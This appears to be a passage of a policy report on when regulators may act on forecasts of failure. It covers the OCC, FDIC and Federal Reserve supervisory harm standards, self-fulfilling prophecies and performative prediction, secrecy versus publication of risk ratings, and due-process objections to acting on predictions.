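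A test that requires harm to be "likely" is stricter than an older one that requires only that it be possible. In 1966 John Horne, who chaired the federal board that oversaw savings associations, gave Congress a definition of unsafe practices that covered conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Members read it into the record in both chambers, and some courts have since treated it as authoritative. According to Crowell & Moring, the older test still applies to individual directors and officers. The agencies had planned to apply the "likely" test to individuals too, but changed their minds because the same careless lending might threaten a small bank and barely affect a huge one. Under that test, a loan officer could have caused large losses at a big bank without consequences and moved on to a smaller one.

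The lower bar for an MRA is harm that "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions, which need not be the most probable ones. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that interest rates rise sharply, and a 70 percent chance that a careless bank suffers material harm if they do. The overall chance of that harm is about 10 percent, but an examiner can treat the rise as foreseeable and ask what it would do to the bank. The agencies say this reasoning could have supported an MRA for a bank exposed to rising rates in 2022, as Silicon Valley Bank was.

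The agencies can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for a violation of banking law without forecasting harm to the bank, but they intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated breaches, insider misconduct or breaches with more than a minimal effect on customers.

### The dispute over "likely"

The agencies asked whether to define "likely" by a minimum percentage, such as 10 or 51 percent. They received 36 comments on their draft.

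Some commenters wanted a threshold of 51 percent, or "more likely than not". One cited a 2012 appeals court decision, *Michael v. FDIC*, in support. The agencies replied that the passage concerned a different provision, on banning individuals from banking, which has its own wording. Others wanted examiners to back their findings with quantifiable evidence, for objectivity and consistency. A fixed number would give a bank a definite claim to contest instead of a vague worry. But 51 percent suits an action that costs about half of what it would save, like the closure in the example. An order to check borrowers' incomes properly costs a far smaller share of what it would save, so a 51 percent threshold would block many orders worth issuing.

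One commenter noted that a percentage alone is also incomplete, because the chance of harm depends on the length of time considered. A bank with a steady 5 percent chance of failing each year is more likely than not to fail within 14 years. Under a 51 percent rule, whether its failure counted as likely would depend on the time limit.

Another commenter wanted harm to be "imminent" or nearly so. There is a good argument for this, since forecasts get much better as failure approaches, and an early order will more often burden a bank that would have recovered. But waiting also makes the order less effective. Suppose, with invented figures again, that three years ahead a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and an order to cut its riskiest lending would avert 60 percent of the loss. Two months ahead, the chance is 60 percent, but the bank has already made the loans and the order would avert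 only 8 percent. With a $40 million loss, the early order saves $2.4 million on average and the late one $1.9 million, even though failure is six times as likely when the late order is issued.

A few critics of the draft wrote that stepping in only once material harm is likely would often be too late to prevent it, which would make the process pointless. Others said the standard would stop examiners from dealing with improbable but very damaging risks. Critics proposed alternatives such as "reasonably foreseeable" harm or harm under plausible stress, arguing that crises arrive suddenly.

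The final rule requires neither a near-term loss nor a quantified one. According to Banking Dive, FDIC chair Travis Hill said examiners can criticize a bank before financial harm occurs, as long as the risk is more than speculative. Some public criticism went further than the text supports. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFREF Opposes Trump Administration Efforts to Weaken Bank Supervision* (2025) warned that the proposal would confine examiners to clear legal violations or "near-term quantifiable losses". Five Democratic senators argued in February 2026 that it would "disarm examiners".

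ICBA, a trade group for community banks, backed the proposal in its *Letter to the OCC and FDIC* (2025) but asked the agencies to keep their ability to address emerging risks. Community banks would save money if examiners issued fewer MRAs, but they may well have a reason to want other banks' problems caught early, because they help pay for the insurance fund.

The agencies kept "likely" without a percentage or a time limit. They argued that nobody can quantify the probability of future events precisely, and that requiring numbers would give "a false sense of precision" because the numbers would rest on subjective assumptions. They said the right period depends on the facts, including how certain the projected conditions are and how large the harm could be. The only lower bound they set was "more than speculative or merely possible." Without a number, two examiners can agree that a bank has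 a 25 percent chance of serious losses and still disagree about whether the law lets them act.

The agencies count a smaller amount of harm as material when a bank is larger, more complex or otherwise riskier, so examiners can object to a problem in one business line of a giant bank that they would overlook at a community bank. Some commenters found it odd to hold small banks to a looser standard. The cost-loss formula partly supports the difference, because a large bank's failure does more damage and so justifies acting sooner. But the agencies lowered only the threshold for harm, and they do not explicitly accept a lower probability when the potential loss is larger.

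### The Federal Reserve's version

The Federal Reserve's guidance to its staff sets thresholds for both the probability and the severity of harm. Under the April 2026 version of its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), staff may issue a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) on safety grounds only for a deficiency that has done significant harm or, if the bank does not fix it in time, would create "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant. There is a newer version of the statement, dated September 24 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

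The Federal Reserve's April text requires staff to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, using whatever tools they have, with enough evidence to show that the estimate is plausible. These are roughly the two numbers that the OCC and FDIC decline to require from their examiners. The Federal Reserve also gives two examples of clearly significant harm. One is a loss that would leave the bank less than well capitalized, including when its assets are counted at market value. The other is a rapid outflow of a significant amount of cash. The first example would let an examiner act on losses that a bank's official capital ratios leave out, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

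Under this guidance, if a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts on a reasonable fix, staff will normally treat it as an observation instead of issuing an MRA. The head of supervision can also make exceptions to the probability and severity standards, within the law. Guidance is easier to reverse than a regulation, so a later head of supervision could change these standards without the public comment process that the OCC and FDIC would normally have to go through to change theirs.

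The new standards also apply to old findings. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes a review, begun in February 2026, of all outstanding safety-related MRAs. Staff close or downgrade those that no longer meet the standard. Banking Dive reports that the FDIC has been closing "a large majority" of its outstanding criticisms and converting many others to MRAs. If the agencies tracked the affected banks, they could test whether the old findings were mostly about paperwork. If so, those banks should do no worse over the next few years than similar banks that never had such findings.

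### A small chance of a very large loss

An example can test the critics' concern about improbable but very damaging risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large bank runs outdated software and has a 3 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that would bring it down and cause $2 billion in losses. Replacing the software costs $5 million and would avert 80 percent of the expected loss. The threshold for acting is 5 / (0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.3 percent. The risk is almost ten times that, and the replacement would avert an average of $48 million in losses in the first year alone.

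A 3 percent chance is not "likely" in the plain meaning of the word. It is also well below the lower of the two percentages that the OCC and FDIC invited comment on. An enforcement order that relied on likely harm to the bank's finances would therefore probably fail.

An MRA has a better chance. The agencies name unsupported operating systems and poor software patching as weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit and that controls elsewhere in a bank may not make up for. An examiner could argue that an attack is a reasonably foreseeable condition and that a bank with these systems could reasonably be expected to suffer material harm in one. The bank could answer that a 3 percent chance is speculation. I think the examiner would have the stronger case, but a lawyer could not promise either side that it would win, because the agencies say only that the result depends on the severity and likelihood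 of the harm.

A practice can also qualify under the wording about the insurance fund if it is likely to present a material *risk* of loss to the fund, which is easier to show than a likely loss. The agencies say this covers practices that materially increase the chance that a bank fails at the fund's expense, and give the example of a bank without proper arrangements for borrowing in an emergency. Outdated software that raises the yearly chance of failure from 0.3 percent to about 3 percent seems to fit. If examiners and courts read the wording this way, the rule reaches many of the cases that its critics worry about. But the agencies also insist that the harm be more than "merely possible," which supports a narrower reading, and the rule took effect too recently to have been applied much.

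The attack would easily meet the severity test in the Federal Reserve's guidance. The probability is harder to classify, because three percent is about ten times the ordinary failure rate, but an examiner might not call it significant in itself.

According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks that AI makes possible. The limits still allow action on such risks, but they treat probability and severity as separate tests, whereas the cost-loss formula multiplies them. The agencies could fix this without adopting any percentages by telling examiners that a lower probability is enough when the possible loss is larger.

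## How a forecast can cause or prevent the failure it predicts

Publishing a forecast can change the probability that a bank or a city fails, because creditors, depositors and officials react to it. The threshold formula doesn't account for this effect because it treats the probability as fixed. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it makes the failure more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the failure less likely, usually because someone acts on the warning.

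### Merton's bank and Morgenstern's objection

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), illustrates the idea with a fictional bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent and can quickly pay out much of its money. A rumor spreads that it is insolvent, two dozen factory workers come in on a Wednesday to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms other depositors. Because banks lend out most of their deposits, it cannot repay everyone at once, and by the end of Thursday it is insolvent.

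Merton added that whoever predicted the collapse will then cite it as proof that they were right from the start. Astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In a footnote, Merton called a prediction that prevents what it predicts a "suicidal prophecy". Later writers renamed the idea several times. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the alternative names.

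Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that start out false. This report also applies the term to warnings that are partly true, as most real ones are. Silicon Valley Bank was already in serious trouble when its depositors ran, and nobody can be sure whether it would have survived without the run.

Merton's remedy was to remove the reason to panic. By his figures, an average of 635 US banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after Congress created federal deposit insurance, the average was 28. Insurance does not explain the whole decline, since the Depression had already closed many weak banks and Congress passed other banking laws at the same time. But the mechanism is convincing, because a fully insured depositor can safely ignore a gloomy forecast, which few of Silicon Valley Bank's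 depositors could do.

Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern reached a broader conclusion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount his 1928 argument that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should ride to Dover after all, and so on without end. Any public prediction of where Holmes will get off therefore gives him a reason to get off somewhere else.

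### When an accurate public forecast exists

Call the published forecast f, and call the true probability of failure after people have reacted to it g(f). The forecast is accurate if

f = g(f)

A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. Morgenstern's objection is, in effect, that there may be none. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, replied that there often is one. Simon considered voters who join the leading side when they see a poll and others who rally to the underdog. All three used the same mathematics, which requires only that g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

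A forecast of 0 can't be too high, so g(0) is at least 0, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so g(1) is at most 1. The curve g starts on or above the diagonal line where outcome equals forecast, and ends on or below it. If g is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

Suppose a city has a 10 percent chance of default if nobody publishes a forecast. Lenders who read a forecast charge the city more, so publishing a forecast f changes the chance of default to g(f) = 0.10 + 0.6f. If the state's analysts publish the 10 percent figure, the risk rises to 16 percent. If they then correct the forecast to 16 percent, the risk rises again, to 19.6 percent.

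| Published forecast | True risk after publication |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 16% | 19.6% |
| 19.6% | 21.8% |
| 21.8% | 23.1% |
| 25% | 25% |

Each correction closes 40 percent of the remaining gap, so the forecasts settle at 0.10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25 percent. That is the only accurate forecast, and it is two and a half times the city's risk before anyone published one. If lenders react more strongly, so that g(f) = 0.10 + 0.9f, the only accurate forecast is 100 percent.

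The same formula can describe a different city. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the true probability moves from its original value toward whatever the expert announces. If the original risk is 25 percent and it moves 60 percent of the way, the formula is again 0.10 + 0.6f. In this city, publishing 25 percent leaves the risk unchanged, and publishing 10 percent would calm lenders and lower the risk to 16 percent. The two cities differ only in what happens when nobody publishes a forecast, so a state that always publishes could not learn from its records which one it has.

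When a forecast can set off a bank run, two different forecasts can each be accurate if published. Suppose depositors stay calm if the forecast chance of failure is below 30 percent and withdraw their money otherwise. The bank's actual chance of failing is 5 percent if they stay calm and 90 percent if they withdraw. A published forecast of 5 percent would be accurate, and so would one of 90 percent. Studying the bank's accounts more closely won't show which is right, because that depends on which one is published. Analysts who start from a guess of 20 percent and adjust it for depositors' reaction will arrive at 5 percent, while those who start from 35 percent will arrive at 90 percent.

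Economists disagree about how often financial crises are self-fulfilling. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper on game theory, lists researchers who explain currency crises, debt crises and credit freezes this way. It also cites Paul Krugman's view that the currency crises of the 1990s are weaker evidence for this explanation than some of those researchers argued.

Help for a failing city can make every possible forecast wrong. Say a city has an 80 percent chance of running out of money, and the state sends aid that cuts the risk to 10 percent whenever the forecast is 50 percent or higher. Any forecast below 50 percent is too low because the risk stays at 80 percent without aid, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high because aid cuts the risk to 10 percent. The jump at the threshold violates the continuity condition that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani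 needed, and public authorities tend to act on thresholds.

The state could make an accurate forecast possible again by making aid proportional to the forecast, so that the risk falls smoothly from 80 percent at a forecast of 0 to 10 percent at a forecast of 100. The accurate forecast is then about 47 percent, which means the city has about a 47 percent chance of failing. When the state announced 80 percent and sent full aid, the forecast was wrong but the risk was only 10 percent, which is better for the city. A conditional forecast, which gives the risk with aid and the risk without it, avoids this choice between accuracy and a lower risk.

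### How much the forecaster has to know

The 1954 argument shows that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes that the forecaster needs to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the accurate forecast changes if they believe it less. A state that has never published scores has no data on how lenders respond to them, so its first few releases are effectively an experiment on the cities it names.

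Others doubt that the conditions hold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think social reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 results seldom apply. Grunberg himself still held, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version in principle.

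Palacio-Vera's own answer depends on whether people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, or "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a run are trackers. In his model, a group with plenty of hermits settles on an outcome that a forecaster can announce without changing it, as long as the forecaster's private estimate is correct. A group of trackers will bring about whatever it fully believes, so a forecast only needs to be credible to come true. This suggests that warnings about large insured banks, or about cities with patient bondholders, some of whom buy when others sell, are less dangerous than warnings about a bank that depends on a few nervous depositors who all talk to each other.

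### Performative prediction

Computer scientists took up the problem much later. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, studies models that change the data they are supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologize" is performing the apology rather than describing one.

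Ordinary machine learning assumes that future cases will resemble past ones whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution map, a rule that gives the data that will appear after an agency starts using a particular model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that result from its use. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. The stable forecasts for the bank run above are 5 and 90 percent.

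Agencies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models every year or so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe when this works. If the world reacts weakly enough to a change in the model, then after k rounds of retraining the distance to the stable model is at most

rᵏ × the starting distance

where r is below 1 and depends on the strength of the reaction and on how the model measures error. In the city example r is 0.6, which is why the corrections settled down. Retraining does not settle down under the aid rule. The state announces 80 percent and sends aid, and only 10 percent of such cities fail. The new model learns this and announces 10 percent, so the aid stops and 80 percent fail. An agency that retrained in good faith every year could alternate between rescuing cities and abandoning them, and its analysts would have a sound statistical reason each time.

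A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data an agency collects while using such a model give the agency no reason to change it. They also note that an agency can lower a model's error by learning, which means predicting the world better as it is, or by steering, which means pushing the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

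Steering could be a problem for any agency that rewards its forecasters only for accuracy. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For an accurate forecast of probability p, this error averages p(1 − p). If the chance of failure after a run in the bank example were 97 percent instead of 90, the average error would be 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0291 for the alarming one, so a forecaster who wanted the best score would start the run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* looks for ways of scoring experts that remove such incentives, and treats it as a requirement that experts not use their forecasts to manipulate the world.

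### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gave a more complete reply to Morgenstern. He proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing in advance how people will react, even if their reaction jumps at a threshold. But the forecasts may have to be partly random.

For each new case, the algorithm chooses a forecast at which its past errors in similar cases cancel out. Over many rounds, it builds a list of prediction rules, one per round, and the final forecaster picks one at random each time it makes a forecast. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, about as fast as in ordinary prediction.

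To apply this idea to the aid rule, the state announces 50 percent for three cities in every seven and sends them aid, so 10 percent of them fail. For the other four, it announces just under 50 percent and sends nothing, so 80 percent fail. On average, half of all the cities fail, almost exactly as forecast. A checker who treats 49.9 and 50 percent as the same forecast would find the state perfectly calibrated. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks like this one, whose results do not change abruptly with tiny differences between forecasts.

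It would also be a bad policy, because half the cities would fail, while announcing an 80 percent risk of failure for all of them would hold failures to 10 percent. The state would also be treating identical cities differently, by lottery, to improve its statistics.

In Perdomo's example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is accurate. Mixing forecasts of 50 percent and just above it can achieve calibration, but the forecasts are then always roughly 50 percent and explain none of the variation in what happens. Their squared error is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 percent for every coin toss. Forecasting 0 would have made the event happen only 1 percent of the time, with a squared error of 0.01. Calibration is still a sensible requirement, but it is weak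 evidence that a forecast is useful.

### Accurate models that harm the people they score

Doctors have the same difficulty with models that predict which patients will die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit less from it.

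A hypothetical example shows how this harm could go unnoticed. Half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60 percent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 percent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 percent without. While the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC for predicting survival is 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, their survival falls from 40 to 20 percent. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups is now larger.

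A state with a limited rescue fund could make this mistake by lending only to cities that look likely to recover. The cities it turned away would fail more often, and the model's predictions would seem accurate. Authorities more often act on high-risk cases instead, which changes how to interpret the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities, and the table below applies them to an authority that now acts only on cases with a high risk of failure.

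| Earlier practice | AUC after the change | What the change did |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on no one | Falls | Helped the high-risk cases |
| Acted on no one | Rises | Harmed the high-risk cases |
| Acted on everyone | Falls | Took useful help away from the low-risk cases |
| Acted on everyone | Rises | Spared the low-risk cases a harmful action |

If an agency had never intervened before it began acting on a model's forecasts, a fall in the model's AUC could mean that the interventions are working, in which case withdrawing the model would be a mistake. The agency would probably think instead that the model was deteriorating. The table holds only if there are two groups and a yes-or-no action, the mix of cases stays the same, and the earlier practice was to treat everybody alike. Few agencies have ever acted on all cases or on none, so the table is more useful as a warning against reading the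 AUC naively than as a test.

They also show that, under the same conditions, a model that was calibrated on old records and is still calibrated after people begin acting on it has not improved any decision. Either the authority is treating everyone as it did before, or it has changed its treatment only where the treatment has no effect. If banks with a forecast of 30 percent still fail 30 percent of the time, their supervisor should therefore ask what the extra examinations have achieved. The 25 percent forecast in the city example is consistent with this result because it is accurate only after publication. Before publication, 10 percent of such cities defaulted.

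Retraining can carry a model's past mistakes into its next version. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting whether predictions change outcomes, cites research showing that heavy reliance on a model raises its false positive rate if it later trains on cases it has already scored. The model then flags a larger share of the cases that would have been fine.

### Who reacts, and how

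A forecast changes nothing by itself, so its effect depends on who learns of it.

Creditors and depositors can withdraw their money fastest, within a day or two in Silicon Valley Bank's case. Lenders to a city can't withdraw overnight, but they can refuse to renew short-term loans or ask for more interest. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a bank predicts that an applicant will probably default and charges a higher rate, and the higher payments cause the default. The Glen Cove councilman who expected New York's stress label to make borrowing harder was describing the same process.

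Staff and customers react more slowly. People with other options tend to leave first, and they are often the people a struggling organization most needs, such as a city's experienced accountants or a small bank's best loan officers. The size of this effect is largely guesswork, because people also leave failing employers that nobody has made a forecast about.

The authority can also cause the outcome itself. A regulator that forecasts a bank's failure also decides when to close the bank, and stricter supervision led to more closures after 2008. The AFST predicts foster placement, which the agency using it requests. In Fybish and Susnjak's medical example, a model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch from life-saving treatment to comfort care, and the patient dies. This can happen even if nobody outside the hospital hears of the forecast.

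Help given in response to a forecast can prevent the failure it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the dying patient with one whom a model flags as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, but who stays well after the hospital arranges extra follow-up care. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that give extra support to students who, a model predicts, will drop out. In such cases, the agency wants its forecast to be wrong.

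Keeping a forecast from the public stops depositors from acting on it, but an authority can still act on its own prediction. Preventing that requires keeping the forecast from the officials who decide the outcome. Allegheny County does this in part by showing its child welfare risk score to screeners but not to investigators. It is therefore more useful for an agency to ask who should see a forecast than whether to publish it, because the first question allows more options.

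### Secrecy or publication

Publishing makes sense if the help it attracts outweighs the flight it causes. Return to the city with a 10 percent risk, whose lenders react so that the risk becomes 0.10 + 0.6f. Now suppose that publication also embarrasses the state legislature into sending aid, which removes a share h of the risk. An accurate forecast must satisfy

f = (1 − h)(0.10 + 0.6f)

If aid halves the risk, the accurate forecast is about 7 percent, and the city is safer than it was before publication. If aid cuts the risk by less than 37.5 percent, the city would have been better off had the state not published the forecast. New York's labels come with training and advice but no money, so they would probably have to work mainly by frightening local officials into action.

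US bank supervisors keep their CAMELS ratings secret, and banks may not advertise them. The FDIC publishes the number of "problem banks", those rated 4 or 5, but doesn't name them. Formal enforcement orders are generally public, so outsiders learn about many of the worst cases, but usually late. The obvious argument for secrecy is that publishing a rating of 5 could start a run within hours. Most banks rated 5 survive, but some might fail if depositors knew their rating.

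Keeping bank ratings secret also protects supervisors from criticism. The public learned only after Silicon Valley Bank failed that its rating had still been satisfactory, so no outsider could have challenged the rating in time. An agency could largely address this problem by publishing ratings several years later, when they would no longer frighten depositors but would still show how well examiners had judged.

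A 2026 proposal would let US banks share supervisory information more widely. The effect depends mostly on who may receive it. Sharing more with a bank's own lawyers and auditors carries little risk of a run and might help the bank fix its problems sooner. Sharing with lenders or investors would be much closer to publication, even if disclosure were voluntary. Most healthy banks would show lenders their ratings if they could, and lenders would assume that a bank that stayed silent was in the weakest tenth. To prevent this, a ban on disclosure would have to cover healthy banks too.

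Stress tests are the main exception to secrecy. Supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, so the result is a conditional forecast. In May 2009, US regulators published results for 19 of the largest banks by name and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion between them. Depositors did not run. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise enough from investors, and only one of the ten, the car lender GMAC, needed more public money to cover its shortfall. Financial markets were also recovering that spring, so the calm was not due to publication alone.

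European regulators published their own stress test results in July 2010, and 84 of 91 banks passed. The two largest Irish banks passed, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. A reassuring forecast does little to calm people who don't believe it, and this one made later European tests harder to believe. In the American tests, money was available for banks that did badly, so a bad result led to help as well as alarm. Having that money available seems to be the main condition for safely publishing forecasts about named banks.

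Colleges have neither insurance nor a rescue fund to protect them, so a forecast that one will close can help cause the closure. In 2019 Edmit, a company that advised American families on the cost of college, prepared a list of private colleges that it expected to close, but withheld it after colleges threatened legal action. The colleges had reason to fear the list, because most small private colleges depend on tuition, and a family choosing between two similar ones will avoid the one that might not last four years. A college that needs 300 new students a year and gets 270 because of a list may well close, and the list would then look accurate.

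But students also had a strong interest in seeing the list. A 2022 study by the association of state higher education officials and the National Student Clearinghouse found that fewer than half of the students whose college closed enrolled anywhere else. By withholding the list, Edmit protected colleges that would have survived, but it also left students unwarned at colleges that went on to close. Nobody can tell whether the protection outweighed the harm without knowing how accurate the list was, and nobody outside the company could check. This is a serious drawback of secrecy, because outsiders can't judge a forecaster's record if the forecasts are never published.

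Massachusetts chose a middle course between secrecy and publication. Mount Ida College, near Boston, had closed in 2018 with only weeks of warning, and in November 2019 the state passed a law requiring officials to screen private colleges' finances every year. Officials keep the results confidential at first, but if they judge a college to be at risk of imminent closure, it must tell its students and prepare a plan for them to finish elsewhere. The law in effect sets a low threshold for private attention and a high one for a public warning. A college that reaches the high threshold will probably close anyway, so a public warning does it little harm, and students still have time to leave. The approach depends on officials being willing to declare the risk imminent early enough, and bank examiners' record on that is not encouraging.

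### Reading a market that expects a rescue

A regulator that doesn't want to publish forecasts can still use other people's. The prices of a bank's shares and bonds reflect what thousands of investors think of its prospects, and they change by the minute. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010) that these prices are less useful when investors know the regulator may step in, because they already include the expected effect of the intervention the regulator is considering.

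In a simple example with invented numbers, a regulator wants to help a bank only if its shares would be worth less than $50 without help, and help would add $30 to their value. If the shares trade at $60, the bank could be sound, with shares worth $60 without help, or troubled, with shares worth $30 without help and investors who expect a rescue. The regulator can't tell which from the price alone.

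A fixed rule doesn't solve the problem. If the regulator promises to help whenever the share price drops below $50, no price can match what the troubled bank's shares are worth. If they trade at $60, the regulator stays away and they are worth only $30, but if they trade at $30, it steps in and they are worth $60. This is the same problem as with the aid rule for cities, except that investors are now the forecasters.

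The regulator can still learn from an ambiguous price if it has some information of its own. The two possible banks behind any ambiguous price differ by $30 in what their shares would be worth without help. Examiners who can estimate that value to within $15 can therefore tell the banks apart, and can then work out the exact value from the price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott conclude that market information and the regulator's information are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. A regulator that cut back on examinations because it already had market prices would learn less from those prices.

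## Due process for people and institutions that have done nothing wrong

The threshold formula adds up harms and benefits across everybody, so it can justify burdening a family that was never going to harm a child, or a bank that was never going to fail. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether the state has a good enough reason to act without finding fault, and on how it treats those it acts on, including whether it gives them reasons and hears their side, which lawyers call due process.

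### The objection to burdens without fault

The objection rests on two premises, that the state may burden people only because of something they did and that a forecast describes only what happened in other, similar cases. If both hold, a forecast can't justify a burden, however accurate it is.

The first premise is too strong, because governments quarantine travelers who may be infectious, order people out of the path of a flood and call citizens for jury duty without suggesting that anyone did wrong. But these burdens are usually short and carry little stigma. It is harder to dismiss the weaker premise that the heavier a burden is and the more it singles people out, the more it needs a basis in their own conduct or consent.

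The second premise is only partly true. The AFST uses a family's own records, including the months a parent spent in jail, so a score reflects some of what the family did. But other families' histories determine how much each record counts, and some of the measurements, such as whether Medicaid paid for a birth, don't describe conduct. Even among reports with the top score, nearly half led to no foster placement within two years, and the score can't be used to tell which ones.

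Courts already rely on statistics, as defenders of forecasts can point out. A fingerprint match convinces a jury partly because two people's prints so rarely match. But a fingerprint is evidence of something that has already happened, so a suspect can answer it with an alibi, which is impossible when the event is only predicted.

The US Supreme Court faced a crude version of the problem in *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972). Illinois law presumed that unmarried fathers were unfit, so when the mother of Peter Stanley's children died, the state took the children without showing that he had neglected them. The state argued that most unmarried fathers were unsuitable parents. The Court replied that some were suitable, and that Stanley was entitled to a hearing on his own fitness. "Procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination," Justice Byron White wrote. A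 model with 126 measurements predicts far better than marital status does, but its forecast for a parent is still based on the record of a group.

### Why banks and cities have a weaker complaint

A bank supervisor can reply that supervision is not punishment. Unlike a fine, an extra examination does not imply that the bank deserved it, only that the supervisor wants to know more. This is a good reply for light steps, but supervisory steps are not always light, as the cost of answering a matter requiring attention (MRA) shows.

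Banks have also agreed to supervision in return for a charter and insurance for their depositors. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced this bargain in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). In May 1946, federal regulators had seized the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice or a hearing. Shareholders sued on its behalf, arguing that the law behind the seizure was unconstitutional. The Court upheld the law and added that an association that had used it to get a charter could not challenge its vital conditions. Otherwise, Justice Robert Jackson wrote, the association might go on forever, whatever abuses its managers committed.

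Nobody can run an insured bank on other terms, so this kind of consent means only that the owners could have chosen another business. Regulators don't treat it as permission to act on every forecast. The 2026 OCC and FDIC rule, for example, requires imprudence as well as risk.

A city may have no due process claim against the state that created it. In *Trenton v. New Jersey* (1923), Trenton claimed a perpetual right to take water from the Delaware River without paying. The state had granted that right to a private water company in 1852, and the city later bought the company. New Jersey charged the city for water above a set amount and won a judgment of $14,310. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not resist the charge, even if the company could have, because neither the Constitution's protection of contracts nor the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process against the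 states, protects a city from its own state. The Court described a municipality as "merely a department of the State" unless the state's constitution gives it more protection.

*Trenton* concerned a water bill, but its reasoning also applies to takeovers. It settles what a city can claim in federal court, but not whether a takeover is fair to residents. Residents, unlike cities, are not departments of the state, and in Flint they lived with the decisions of managers they had not elected.

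Offering help needs less justification than imposing control, because towns can decline training and parents can decline support. The distinction is less clear when the agency offering support can also remove children, because parents may not feel free to refuse.

### Why families have the strongest complaint

The state does not create or charter families, and US constitutional law treats the right to raise one's children as a basic liberty. A county investigation goes ahead whether or not the parents want it.

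In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a scholar of social work, defended scoring families anyway. The county had asked them to review the AFST before it went into use. They mainly argue that the tool runs only after somebody has phoned in a concern. The call gives the county some ground for looking into that particular family, which it would not have if it scored every child at birth. Waiting for a call also reduces the number of families whose records the county reads. They also argue that if screeners were already entitled to look up the same records, the tool is a better way of doing something already permitted. They add that this argument is only as strong as the claim that a diligent screener could, in principle, have found the same information.

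A screener could have found the records without the tool, but could hardly have derived from them what the tool does. Nobody who makes dozens of decisions a day can weigh 126 measurements consistently, and that limitation used to give families some privacy. The call also justifies less of the county's response than it seems to. If a teacher makes identical calls about two families, and one scores 10 and the other 19, only the second faces an investigation by default. The call led the county to look up both families, but the difference in how it treated them comes from the forecast alone.

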